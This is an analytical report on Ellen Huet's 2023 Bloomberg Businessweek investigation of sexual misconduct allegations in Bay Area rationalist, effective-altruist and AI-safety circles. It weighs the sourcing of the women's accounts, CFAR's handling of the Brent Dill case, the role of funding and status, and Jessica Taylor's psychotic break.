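# Ellen Huet's 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation of rationalist and effective-altruist AI-risk circles

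## The article, its author and the communities it describes

"The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession" is a feature article by the American journalist Ellen Huet, published in Bloomberg Businessweek on 7 March 2023. It describes a cluster of communities in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members worry that artificial intelligence may destroy humanity, and reports allegations of sexual misconduct made by women in those communities. This account is based on long published extracts, not the full text.

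Huet's central claim, based on interviews with eight women, is that sexual harassment and abuse are "distressingly common" among rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers. In her explanation, the prospect of an AI catastrophe gave people a reason to excuse the men. She also described how donors' money moved toward AI risk and how some researchers suffered psychotic episodes that they linked to their fears about AI. The rationalist movement, she wrote, "valorizes extremes", and a way of thinking that gives its followers clarity can also "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior".

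The feature's web address contains the words "effective altruism's problems go beyond Sam Bankman-Fried", naming a movement that the headline leaves out. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, enters the story as a donor. News sites usually build such addresses from a headline, sometimes an early one, but the address alone doesn't show who chose the words or when. A reader going by the address would expect an article about effective altruism, but much of Huet's reporting concerns rationalists.

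### Huet's other reporting

Huet covered crime and breaking news at the San Francisco Chronicle and technology at Forbes before she joined Bloomberg in December 2015. Her best-known work concerns OneTaste, a San Francisco company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", a fifteen-minute practice in which a partner strokes a woman's genitals. In June 2018 she reported allegations of coercion and abusive labour practices at the company in "The Dark Side of the Orgasmic Meditation Company", published in Bloomberg Businessweek. That November she reported that the FBI was looking into OneTaste.

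In June 2023, three months after the AI feature, Hurtado and Huet (2023) reported that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had charged OneTaste's founder, Nicole Daedone, and its former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz. A jury convicted both women of forced labour conspiracy in June 2025. In March 2026 a judge sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*. Bloomberg Law's *OneTaste Founder Sentenced to 9 Years in Prison* (2026) credited the report of the sentencing to Huet and Patricia Hurtado. Huet's book on the company, *Empire of Orgasm* (2025), came out in November 2025 and builds on the 2018 article.

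Huet has also hosted two seasons of *Foundering*, a narrative podcast from Bloomberg Technology, according to her website. The first, in 2020, covered the rise and fall of the office-rental company WeWork and its co-founder Adam Neumann in seven episodes. The second, in 2024, covered the history of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and how far listeners should trust its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The 2023 feature has much in common with this work, especially the OneTaste reporting. In both cases people joined a group for its ideas and ended up living, working and sleeping with its other members. The rationalists and AI-safety researchers hoped to save the world, and OneTaste, Huet writes in a summary of *Empire of Orgasm*, "hoped orgasm would change the world". Prosecutors said that OneTaste's leaders kept members under "constant surveillance in communal homes", and trial witnesses testified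 that the leaders had threatened them with ostracism. Women also told Huet about shared houses and ostracism in the AI scene. The podcast seasons deal less with sex or communal life, but they too cover followers who put great trust in a leader with a grand plan.

The comparison is limited because OneTaste was a company, while rationalists and effective altruists have no common employer or single chain of command. A jury convicted two OneTaste executives of running a conspiracy, which prosecutors dated from about 2006 to May 2018. The accusations in the 2023 feature concern individual men in a loose network. The OneTaste verdict supports Huet's record of reporting on closed groups, since she published her allegations seven years earlier, but it is not evidence about what happened in Berkeley.

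### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalist community formed around a few blogs. In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human reasoning. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, a new site that is both a blog and a forum. The essays, known as the Sequences, deal with cognitive biases and with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. Rationalists want to hold true beliefs and to get better at achieving their goals. In 2013 Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular contributors, started Slate Star Codex, which became the community's other main gathering place.

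Between 2010 and 2015, Yudkowsky published the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) in instalments. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story.

The movement has no membership list, so surveys of LessWrong users give only a rough idea of who belongs to it. Of the 558 users who answered a 2023 survey, 75% were cisgender men, 10% were women, and the rest were transgender or non-binary. Most were between 25 and 35. But only about half lived in the United States, and people who answer a website's survey may differ considerably from those who attend parties in Berkeley.

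Concern about AI is common across the movement's institutions. Yudkowsky had already helped to create the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk. The fear is that a machine will greatly surpass people in ability and pursue aims that conflict with human survival. In this report, "AI-doom belief" means the belief that advanced AI may soon kill or permanently disempower humanity. AI-safety researchers try to prevent that outcome and less drastic harms from AI. Some of them are rationalists, but AI safety is a field of work rather than a movement, and many of its researchers work for companies and universities.

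The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI. It runs workshops that teach mental habits drawn from psychology and behavioural economics, and held about 60 between 2012 and early 2020. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on improving the thinking of people who work to reduce the risk from AI. Of the three organisations, LessWrong gives rationalists a place to write and argue, MIRI does research, and CFAR trains people.

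Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement with roots in academic philosophy. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The name dates from 2011, and philosophers who shaped the movement include Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Effective altruists give money to charities that fight disease in poor countries, campaign for farmed animals, and work on threats to humanity's survival. Support for this last cause often rests on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that vast numbers of people may live in the future, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could be worth a great deal. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences, and its Community Health team receives reports of misconduct.

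Surveys show some overlap between rationalists and effective altruists. In 2016, 664 of 3,060 LessWrong users surveyed (21.7%) identified as effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 that share had fallen to 8.2%, so most effective altruists had found the movement another way by the time Huet wrote. These figures cover the movements as a whole, and the overlap in the Bay Area was probably much greater.

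Many rationalists there lived together in group houses, which often also served for parties and professional networking. Some were polyamorous, with several romantic partners and everyone's knowledge of the arrangement. According to Huet, the social scene "overlapped heavily with the AI industry" and included founders, executives, investors and researchers. A newcomer who wanted a career in AI could easily meet people at a house party who might hire her or fund her work.

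### Money, FTX and the timing of the feature

Money also tied the communities together. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in the EA movement, gets its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote a blog post about his new determination to prevent an AI disaster. By Huet's account, Open Philanthropy gave $2 million to longtermist causes in 2015, and by 2021 it was giving them over $100 million a year. In 2019 it gave $7.7 million to MIRI, one of the rationalists' central institutions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave MIRI another $5 million in cash and cryptocurrency.

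Sam Bankman-Fried soon outspent other individual donors. He was a long-standing effective altruist who founded FTX and became a billionaire in 2021. He brought together leading figures in the movement to run his Future Fund, which was to give $100 million a year to longtermist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and left customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion, as Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. The fund also lost its money in the collapse.

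Bankman-Fried had not yet stood trial when Huet's feature appeared. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy later in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News (*Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the rationalist site LessWrong, had received FTX money, and in 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sought the return of about $5 million.

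The fraud had put effective altruism on the front pages and raised the question of how its leaders had come to trust Bankman-Fried, though it had nothing to do with sexual misconduct. In February 2023 TIME published a report on sexual harassment in the movement, and Huet's feature followed about a month later. For effective altruists, it was the third damaging event in four months. Neither FTX nor the TIME report had been mainly about rationalists.

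### Why the distinction between the movements matters

Huet wrote that the "borders of any community this pedantic can be difficult to define," and noted that some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. She called one writer and one group house "rationalist-adjacent." In her main finding, however, she treated rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers as a single subculture.

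That choice affects what her evidence can support. Some of the conduct she described took place at EA meetups, while in another case CFAR had to deal with complaints. The first is evidence about effective altruism and the second about a rationalist institution, but neither is much evidence about a student EA group in London. Finding out whether misconduct was more common than elsewhere also requires deciding whose conduct to count and how many people the group contains, and the answer could differ between a few Berkeley houses and a worldwide movement.

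Responsibility also depends on this distinction. CEA can bar a man from its conferences, but it does not control who comes to dinner at a rationalist group house. CFAR can ban someone from its workshops, and LessWrong's moderators can close an account, but closing an account does little for a woman who keeps meeting the same man at parties. An AI company has power over its own staff and hardly anyone else. It is fair to say that "the community" failed to act only if some person or organisation within it knew of the complaint and could have acted on it.

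When the feature came out, some effective altruists replied that it was basically about rationalists. They had a point about many of the new allegations, but the defence is limited because EA money had helped build rationalist institutions and the two movements shared members, houses and a job market. A woman who worked on AI in Berkeley could not easily avoid one movement by choosing the other. The separation between the movements also made it easier for each to treat a complaint as the other's responsibility.

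## The women's accounts and how they were sourced

Huet interviewed eight women "at all levels of the community". All described casual misogyny, and five said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some of the five spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. Women who had gone to the police or to community mediators told her that people branded them as trouble and ostracised them, while the men were protected.

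The conduct varies widely in seriousness. Bryk, a writer, said that a prominent rationalist once told her she was a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". At EA meetups, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google Brain, met men who hit on her despite already having partners and lectured her about monogamy being outdated. Several women said that influential older men used the scene's acceptance of polyamory and large age gaps to get more partners, though Huet noted that neither is harmful in itself. The most serious accounts concern sexual assault and the loss of work after a complaint.

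Some of this can be checked against other sources. A month before Huet's feature, TIME published *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (2023), in which seven women connected to EA alleged misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people. It checked the women's accounts with others who had been involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time. Gopalakrishnan, Sonia Joseph and Rochelle Shen appear in both articles, and some of the anonymous women may too, so the two articles together cover fewer than fifteen women. CFAR also published a detailed account of its own failings in the Brent Dill case, *CFAR's Mistakes Regarding Brent* (2019).

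The support for Huet's main accounts is uneven:

| Account | Who gave it | Support beyond the speaker's word |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse by Brent Dill | Two former partners | Published posts; CFAR called the allegations credible |
| Dinner with an older founder | Sonia Joseph | Her roommate confirmed to TIME that Joseph had told her about it |
| Assault by a community member | Angela Pang | Her later public comment describes CEA's handling of her complaint |
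| Misconduct by an AI researcher | A woman who had dated him | A report to the San Francisco police |
| Mediator's concern for a man's career | Rochelle Shen | A similar mediation in TIME |
| Propositions at EA meetups | Keerthana Gopalakrishnan | Her forum post of November 2022 |
| Abuse by a prominent AI researcher, then lost work | An anonymous woman | None known |

### The Brent Dill case

Dill was a rationalist who volunteered and worked for CFAR. In 2018 two people accused him of abusing them while they were in relationships with him. Huet reports that both were 19 and he was about twice their age. They said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme BDSM scenes that went far beyond what they were comfortable with. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

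He had moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley in 2014. Over the next few years he attended two CFAR workshops and worked as a volunteer or contractor at three other events. He told several staff members that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which most of them took as an unwanted offer of help. Many staff members sometimes found him manipulative or unethical. They decided case by case to keep him away from a number of events, but never looked into whether he was dangerous.

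One of the three events was a 2017 camp for high-school students. Dill invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. The student had already decided not to go by the time several staff members stepped in, and does not believe the episode caused any harm. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but still let him attend other events.

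In January 2018 a former partner of Brent Dill took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel CFAR had set up the year before to advise on who could attend its events. One of its three members worked for CFAR and the other two were outside volunteers. In April the panel recommended against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel had left the allegations out of its report for privacy reasons, so by CFAR's account its leaders didn't know the complaint was about abuse. CFAR later admitted it should have noticed something was wrong anyway, since the report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release".

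Three posts on the blogging site Medium made the allegations public in September 2018. In response, the panel emailed a number of people in the community about its earlier investigation. Huet quoted the panel's summary, which described Dill as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and as someone who "embodies a rare kind of agency".

Two days after that email, CFAR apologised, provisionally banned Dill and disbanded the panel. Its statement listed three faults in the email. The panel had named an accuser who had trusted it to be discreet. It had presented a narrow decision about access to events as a verdict on Dill and all the accusations against him. It had also wrongly claimed that the Medium posts contained nothing new. According to the 2019 account, the panel had already known most of what was in the first post, but not what was in the other two.

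The September apology mentioned neither the youth camp nor Dill's friendships with CFAR staff. The 2019 account mentions both, and in it CFAR also said it believed that Dill had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners". This was CFAR's judgement rather than a court's, but CFAR had strong reasons to avoid making it. CFAR blamed itself for thinking too little about safety and for not making sure that the panel learned how to investigate abuse. For example, the panel had no policy on when to contact an accused man's other former partners. CFAR knew of no serious harm from Dill's dealings with the organisation itself, but many people had told it that they met him at its events or trusted him more because they saw him there.

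Huet's much shorter version agrees with these documents on the main facts but compresses the timing. The phrase "terribly inadequate", which she quoted as part of the apology, comes from the 2019 account and describes CFAR's response to the panel's April report. CFAR's leaders said they had not known of the abuse claims, though her summary could suggest that they had, and that they cleared Dill because he was useful. The panel did know and still praised him as an asset to CFAR. The ban came only after the accusers went public.

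### Sonia Joseph's dinner in two versions

Joseph, an AI researcher, told Huet that when she was 22, someone encouraged her to have dinner with a startup founder of about 40 in the rationalist scene, because he had a close connection to the investor Peter Thiel. At dinner the man bragged that Yudkowsky had modelled a professor in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on him. He also told her that a sexual relationship between a girl of 12 and a grown man was normal, and even a noble way to pass on knowledge. Then, she said, he followed her home and insisted on staying. He slept on her living-room floor, and she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

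TIME had reported the story a month earlier. In its version, the dinner took place in 2018 at a Japanese restaurant in New York, when Joseph was still in college, and the man was nearly twice her age. He argued that "pedophilic relationships between very young women and older men" were a good way to transfer knowledge. Joseph said she felt he was grooming her. The roommate's confirmation also comes from TIME.

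The two versions agree on Joseph's age, the age gap and the man's peculiar argument about knowledge. TIME did not mention a 12-year-old or the overnight stay, the most alarming parts of what Joseph told Huet. Reporters choose different details from long interviews, so the absence of these details from TIME is only weak evidence against them. But the roommate's confirmation can't be taken to cover the overnight stay, because TIME did not report it.

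TIME called the man a prominent figure in the AI field "connected to EA", while Huet put him in the "rationalist sphere". Huet's label is probably more accurate. In a reply under *EA Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, a forum thread about the TIME article, CEA's Community Health team wrote that TIME's description resembled a public accusation against someone formerly involved in the rationalist community. CEA had banned that person from its events for almost five years. The team could not be sure this was the same man, and it had not known about the dinner until recently.

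TIME also reported an allegation by another woman, who had dated the man several years before the dinner. She said he once tried to put his penis in her mouth while she was asleep. The Community Health team already knew of this allegation and had been in contact with her. The allegation, if true, is much more serious than anything Joseph described, but it does not confirm what happened at the dinner or afterwards.

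### Angela Pang's complaint

Angela Pang, 28 when the feature appeared, got to know rationalists through posts on Quora. She told Huet that someone in the community assaulted her, at first admitted wrongdoing and later denied it. "Everyone believed me, but them believing it wasn't enough," she said. She compared the community's reaction to a time in her childhood when shoppers in a grocery store stared at violence in her family and then went on shopping.

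After the feature came out, Pang wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, had handled her case "extremely respectfully". Wise had wanted to ban the man, while Pang had hoped for more options, and there had not been enough "structural support" to reach an outcome that satisfied her. She thought CEA had done a decent job. Her complaint was "much, much more" with the culture of certain parts of the rationalist community, where she said a lack of moderation left abusers feeling empowered. She added that she and the man were working on a joint statement.

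In the comment, she doesn't retract anything she told Huet. But it makes her a poor example of the pattern of a community ostracising a woman and protecting the man, because people believed her and an official was ready to exclude him. She was disappointed that so little happened after people believed her. The comment also bears on who was responsible, since she praised an effective altruist organisation and blamed rationalist culture.

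### The police and the mediators

One woman told Huet that an AI researcher she had begun dating committed sexual misconduct against her, and that she reported him to the San Francisco police. She said her allegations polarised the community and that people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She later moved to Canada, where she still works in AI. She asked Huet not to name the man, to protect herself from retaliation. A police report shows that she was willing to make the accusation to the authorities in California, where knowingly making a false report of a crime is an offence. It does not show what investigators found.

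TIME confirmed that two police reports existed about the male co-leader of a shared house in San Francisco, though neither is necessarily the one Huet described. In late 2021 an ex-girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct. The house's female co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. Both women said they had gone to the police, who confirmed the reports but would not release them. The man denied both allegations. He said his ex-girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup, and that the co-leader was using the allegations to keep control of the house. CEA's Community Health team had heard concerns about him about a year before the TIME article and had decided not to admit him to its future events.

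The residents discussed the accusation in a shared document. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that this implied a 27% to 96% chance "that you are living with someone who has done something horrible". The figures fit a group of about 31 people. If each has a 1% chance of being an offender, the chance that at least one is an offender is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. At 10% each, it is 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to any group of that size before anyone has complained, so it has no bearing on whether this man did what two women said he did.

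The residents then brought in a mediator. Two people who took part told TIME that the mediator cast doubt on the accuser. The female co-leader recalled the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome was the destruction of the man's career, and also "You should never go to the police." The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented. She said that she often advised against involving the police because it can retraumatise people, and that she talked about careers to predict what an accused man might do if he became desperate. She also said she believed all the women, and admitted that she had not handled any of the cases perfectly. In another case, she had been involved with the accused man herself while recommending that he see a coach about consent. She told TIME that she didn't consider this an official mediation.

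Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house, gave Huet a similar account. She said that a woman mediating a sexual misconduct allegation repeatedly told Shen to think about the repercussions for the man. "You don't want to ruin his career," Shen recalled her saying. "You want to think about the consequences for the community." Shen also told TIME that people in the movement "want to keep it all in the family". TIME did not connect her with the mediation at the San Francisco house, so its reporting makes her account more plausible but does not confirm it. As far as CEA's Community Health team knew, it had not dealt with her before the TIME article.

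### Anonymous accounts and retaliation

The most serious claim of retaliation comes from a woman who asked Huet not to identify her. She said that a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her and that, after she confronted him, she lost job offers, conference talks and invitations to AI events. Others in the community told her that her allegations were harming efforts to advance AI safety. One person suggested that an "agentic" option would be for her to kill herself, using the community's slang for taking bold, self-directed action toward one's goals.

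Parts of this story should be possible to check, because employers and conference organisers usually send offers and cancellations by email, and a reporter could ask to see them. It would be harder to prove why the offers disappeared, since few employers would write down that they had dropped a candidate for accusing a colleague. Readers can't weigh the evidence while both the woman and the researcher are unnamed, but the professional punishment she describes is a good reason for her to stay anonymous.

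Anonymity alone is a poor reason to dismiss an account, as one case from TIME's reporting shows. A woman told TIME anonymously that an influential figure in EA arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and expected her to stay at his home. She said that when she arrived, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. CEA's community liaison confirmed on the forum that the woman had brought the concern to CEA. The boards of Effective Ventures, the charities that then housed CEA, later investigated the man's conduct, called it sexual misconduct and concluded that it had caused substantial harm. Their finding supports TIME's reporting but is not evidence about the researcher in Huet's article.

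Others described retaliation too. An accuser told TIME that friends cut her off in similarly worded text messages, "as if there was a template". An AI researcher who was one of TIME's sources later published a long first-person account under the pseudonym Lucretia. She wrote that a Silicon Valley AI community retaliated after she reported harm, and she warned other women about untrained mediators and "investigators" whom the accused man may have chosen and paid. Her account adds detail but may not be a separate case, since she could be one of the women whose stories had already appeared in print.

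### The dispute over Gopalakrishnan's post

Huet wrote that Gopalakrishnan's forum post about her experiences "was strongly downvoted, and she eventually removed it". Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the claim that it was strongly downvoted. The post, "Women and Effective Altruism", went up in November 2022, and an archived copy shows a score of 64 points from more than 200 votes. A score well above zero on that forum normally means that readers liked a post.

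Still, many people must have voted against the post. If there had been 200 votes worth one point each, a score of 64 would mean 132 in favour and 68 against. The real split is unknown because the forum gives some votes more weight than others. "Controversial" would have been a fair description, while "strongly downvoted" suggests that the community rejected the post. Huet may have taken that description from Gopalakrishnan, who called the post "heavily downvoted" on her website.

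The second half of the sentence is right. On 20 November 2022, *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?* (Haupt, 2022) asked why the page had disappeared. Haupt had got the impression from a quick look that it had started a healthy discussion. Another user replied that Gopalakrishnan had asked for its removal because of the comments, and she confirmed this. She had hoped to prompt action from within the community, but felt that the replies were "mob-like" and either treated harassment as normal, dismissed it or attacked her. She had posted under her own name and increasingly felt unsafe. According to TIME, one commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people. CEA's Community Health team saw "quite a few supportive messages" and wrote to ask whether she wanted to share more about the incidents.

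## How the article connects misconduct to AI-doom belief and community structure

In her central sentence on causes, Huet writes that "opportunists used the prospect of impending doom to excuse vile acts of abuse". Opportunists would presumably have behaved badly even without the belief in AI doom. On this reading, the belief matters mostly after the abuse, when friends, employers and mediators decide how to respond, though an abuser who expects to be forgiven also has less reason to hold back.

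In Huet's account, people who believe extinction is near stop caring about smaller things, and those who work on AI gain money and prestige. They keep that status in houses and at parties, where clever arguments make ordinary rules seem optional. When a woman complains, people tell her she is harming the work. Witnesses describe some of these connections directly, while Huet infers others.

### When everything else looks small

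Qiaochu Yuan began spending time with rationalists in 2013, as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends who weren't devoted to preventing it. He told Huet that this frame of mind "really distorts your ability to care about anything else". He also thought it made people easy to manipulate.

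Yuan was describing his own life, not sexual misconduct. Huet makes the connection herself, writing that the "inability to care was most apparent" in the alleged mistreatment of women. The connection is plausible, but a man who stops saving for retirement because he thinks the world is ending may still be appalled when someone assaults a friend.

The woman who reported an AI researcher to the San Francisco police provides better support. She had earlier heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders and asked her peers about them. By her account, they dismissed the allegations as minor character flaws, unimportant next to the threat of an AI apocalypse. This is one person's recollection, paraphrased by Huet, but it directly describes people using AI risk to excuse misconduct.

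Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, describes something similar in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups that had turned harmful or come close to it. Most insisted that the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem, although isolation and personal dynamics made it worse. Brennan writes that expecting extinction can "make it difficult to care about much of anything else", which is almost exactly what Yuan said.

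Brennan also tells of Mike Blume, who benefited from the same belief that cut Yuan off from his friends. Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he got out of bed by telling himself that the entire future depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives to AI-safety and global-health charities.

### Money, status and deference

Huet reported that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants grew more than fiftyfold in six years. The starting figure was low partly because the funder was new to the field. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists were involved. Longtermist grants also cover dangers other than AI, so not all of the increase went to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives a later running total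 for AI alone of more than $450 million across over 320 grants.

A single grant could support much of an organisation. Huet gives 2019 as the date of Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant to MIRI, but MIRI (2020) announced it in April 2020, as $7,703,750 over two years. Together with about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, this brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

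Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, told Huet that status mattered as well as money. When high-status people called AI risk a vital research area, others deferred because agreeing put them "in the cool kids group", and anyone who didn't get it was seen as not smart enough or not good enough. She said she had never been clear how people could tell whether their work was making AI safer. If results are that hard to measure, a researcher's reputation matters more, and so does the goodwill of the people who can damage it.

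When the feature appeared, Hesketh-Rowe worked for Leverage Research, which Brennan describes as out of favour with rationalists. She may have had her own disputes with the community, but she had also run effective altruism's central organisation. An anonymous former member told Huet that anyone "smart enough or quantitative enough" faced similar pressure to drop everything for AI safety. A woman working at a large AI-safety hub replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that she had felt the pressure too, but found the conversations respectful and open-minded.

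In Vox, a critic who had obtained a 2019 CEA draft described a cruder ranking. Some of CEA's leaders were testing a score for conference attendees called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Under the draft, people working on global poverty or climate change scored low, and those working on AI or directly for EA organisations scored highest. People also lost points for an IQ of 100. CEA discarded the proposal, so it is evidence of how some leaders thought about people in 2019 rather than of how CEA treated them.

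Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy funded many people who disagreed about the risks from AI. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking. These examples count against the idea that its money bought agreement, but disputing a forecast with a funder is much safer than accusing one of the funder's favourite researchers of assault. Hesketh-Rowe describes deference on research priorities, and Huet infers that the same deference protected men accused of misconduct.

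### Shared lives and optional rules

The overlap between work and private life has much firmer support. Several women told Huet that they suffered professionally as well as socially after an assault or a complaint, as one would expect when a researcher's colleagues are also her housemates, friends and former partners.

According to Brennan, researchers at Leverage lived together and mostly dated within the group. The organisation arranged their meals and transport and handled their mail, and some found themselves helpless after they left. By contrast, one former CFAR employee wrote that relationships with friends and family outside the community had grown stronger during the job.

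Huet also writes that some rationalists called outsiders "normies" or "NPCs", after the non-player characters in video games who have a few lines and no part in the plot. Many argued, she writes, that rationality had made these outsiders' moral codes obsolete. At parties, rationalists "debugged" each other with aggressive questioning meant to improve their thinking, and some took psychedelics to "jailbreak" their minds and become more agentic.

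Huet's sources support part of this. The men who lectured Gopalakrishnan about monogamy, and the founder who had dinner with Joseph, treated common moral rules as mistakes that smarter people can recognize. Their arguments had nothing to do with AI, so they are evidence of intellectual arrogance more than of AI-doom belief.

Brennan traces the danger to two rationalist virtues: "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and agency, which can mean breaking rules to reach a goal. Together they make it easy for a bad argument to lead to a bad act. Several of Brennan's interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. They said Dill convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once his depression lifted, so no sacrifice for his sake could be too large. That reasoning doesn't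 depend on beliefs about AI. Brennan advises people to distrust long, abstract arguments, particularly when they conclude that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters.

### Complaints and the paper clip maximizer

The last connection the article draws is the claim that accusations damage the mission. Others in the community said this openly to the anonymous woman who accused a prominent AI researcher of abuse. Huet's other examples are less direct. The CFAR panel praised Dill for sharing the organisation's strategy, which by then centred on AI risk. The mediator whom Rochelle Shen described worried about the man's career and the community, as a mediator in a church or a law firm might.

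The argument also fails even if AI safety matters more than anything, because abusers drive out women the field needs. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that predatory behaviour is strong evidence that a man was never serious about doing good, and that punishing him would deter others. Someone who believes in AI doom therefore has good reasons to take a complaint seriously. The women said that people did offer the excuse, but it doesn't follow from the belief.

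Huet brings her argument together with the paper clip maximizer, a well-known thought experiment in AI safety. Someone gives a very capable machine the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The machine turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people, because its goal gives them no value, not because it hates them. The thought experiment illustrates how a powerful system can do enormous harm in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal if nothing else counts.

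Huet writes that AI-safety researchers all know the paper-clip story, but few notice that their own subculture is "mimicking that tunnel vision". In her comparison, saving the world is their paper clip and the women are collateral damage. This shows how a single aim can crowd out everything else, but it fits the aim itself less well. The machine does exactly what its goal requires, because that goal leaves people out entirely. The researchers hope to save people, including these women, so a researcher who ignores abuse fails by his own standard.

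### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

Huet's most detailed example of harm from AI fears is Jessica Taylor's psychotic break in October 2017. Taylor, who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she was catatonic, afraid that any movement would hurt someone. Huet says she was in hospital for three weeks. Taylor writes that she spent one to two weeks there, then two weeks in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression.

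She names many causes. She had taken psychedelics to try to fix several deep mental problems at once, and she was losing sleep. In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to think human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and the organisation became very secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask each other about their work. People warned her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, and discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when it would arrive. She came to feel that solving the problem was uniquely her job. Most of her social life was also inside the community, with little separation from work.

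In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she adds that her job involved thinking about AI systems that might torture astronomical numbers of people. She sees her delusion of having created hell as a natural extension of this. But she identifies the main cause as the combination of such ideas with pressure not to discuss them, and she lists other influences, including a novel that vividly depicts hell and a psychotherapist's book about evil. She says she was tracing causes rather than assigning moral blame. In the first post, she wrote that she wasn't sorry to have chosen MIRI over Google.

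Huet wrote that Taylor's experience "wasn't an isolated incident". Taylor counted at least three other people in the immediate circle around MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, accepted in a comment under the post that there had been a cluster of cases but disputed the cause. He attributed most of them to a circle around an outside critic of MIRI and CFAR, whose followers, he said, mixed psychedelic drugs with talk of how corrupt society was. After speaking to the critic, who denied this, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the rationalist network around 2017, but still disagreed about the critic's role.

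Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked much with this critic, and that he had been a minor influence. At least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic without significant contact with him or with the splinter-group leader whom Alexander also blamed. So the cases were probably connected, as Huet suggests, but nobody has shown that fear of AI connected them.

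Taylor's story supports Huet's larger argument by suggesting that constantly thinking about catastrophe, amid secrecy and drug use, may have helped make someone ill. These causes don't include sexual misconduct, but her story most closely resembles the women's accounts in the pressure to keep quiet. Taylor says executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR.

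### Explanations that need no AI-doom belief

Even if nobody in Berkeley had worried about AI, a few men would still have had a say over jobs and grants, and newcomers would still have met them at parties in shared houses. A woman who turned one of them down, or accused him, would have risked both her career and her friendships. Unclear rules about what was a date and what was a work meeting would have made advances easier to attempt and harder to complain about. Similar abuse happens in industries that have no theory of human extinction. One woman on the Effective Altruism Forum saw similar patterns in a book about abuse in Hollywood and the arts, where powerful men also control the money and people who speak up lose a great deal.

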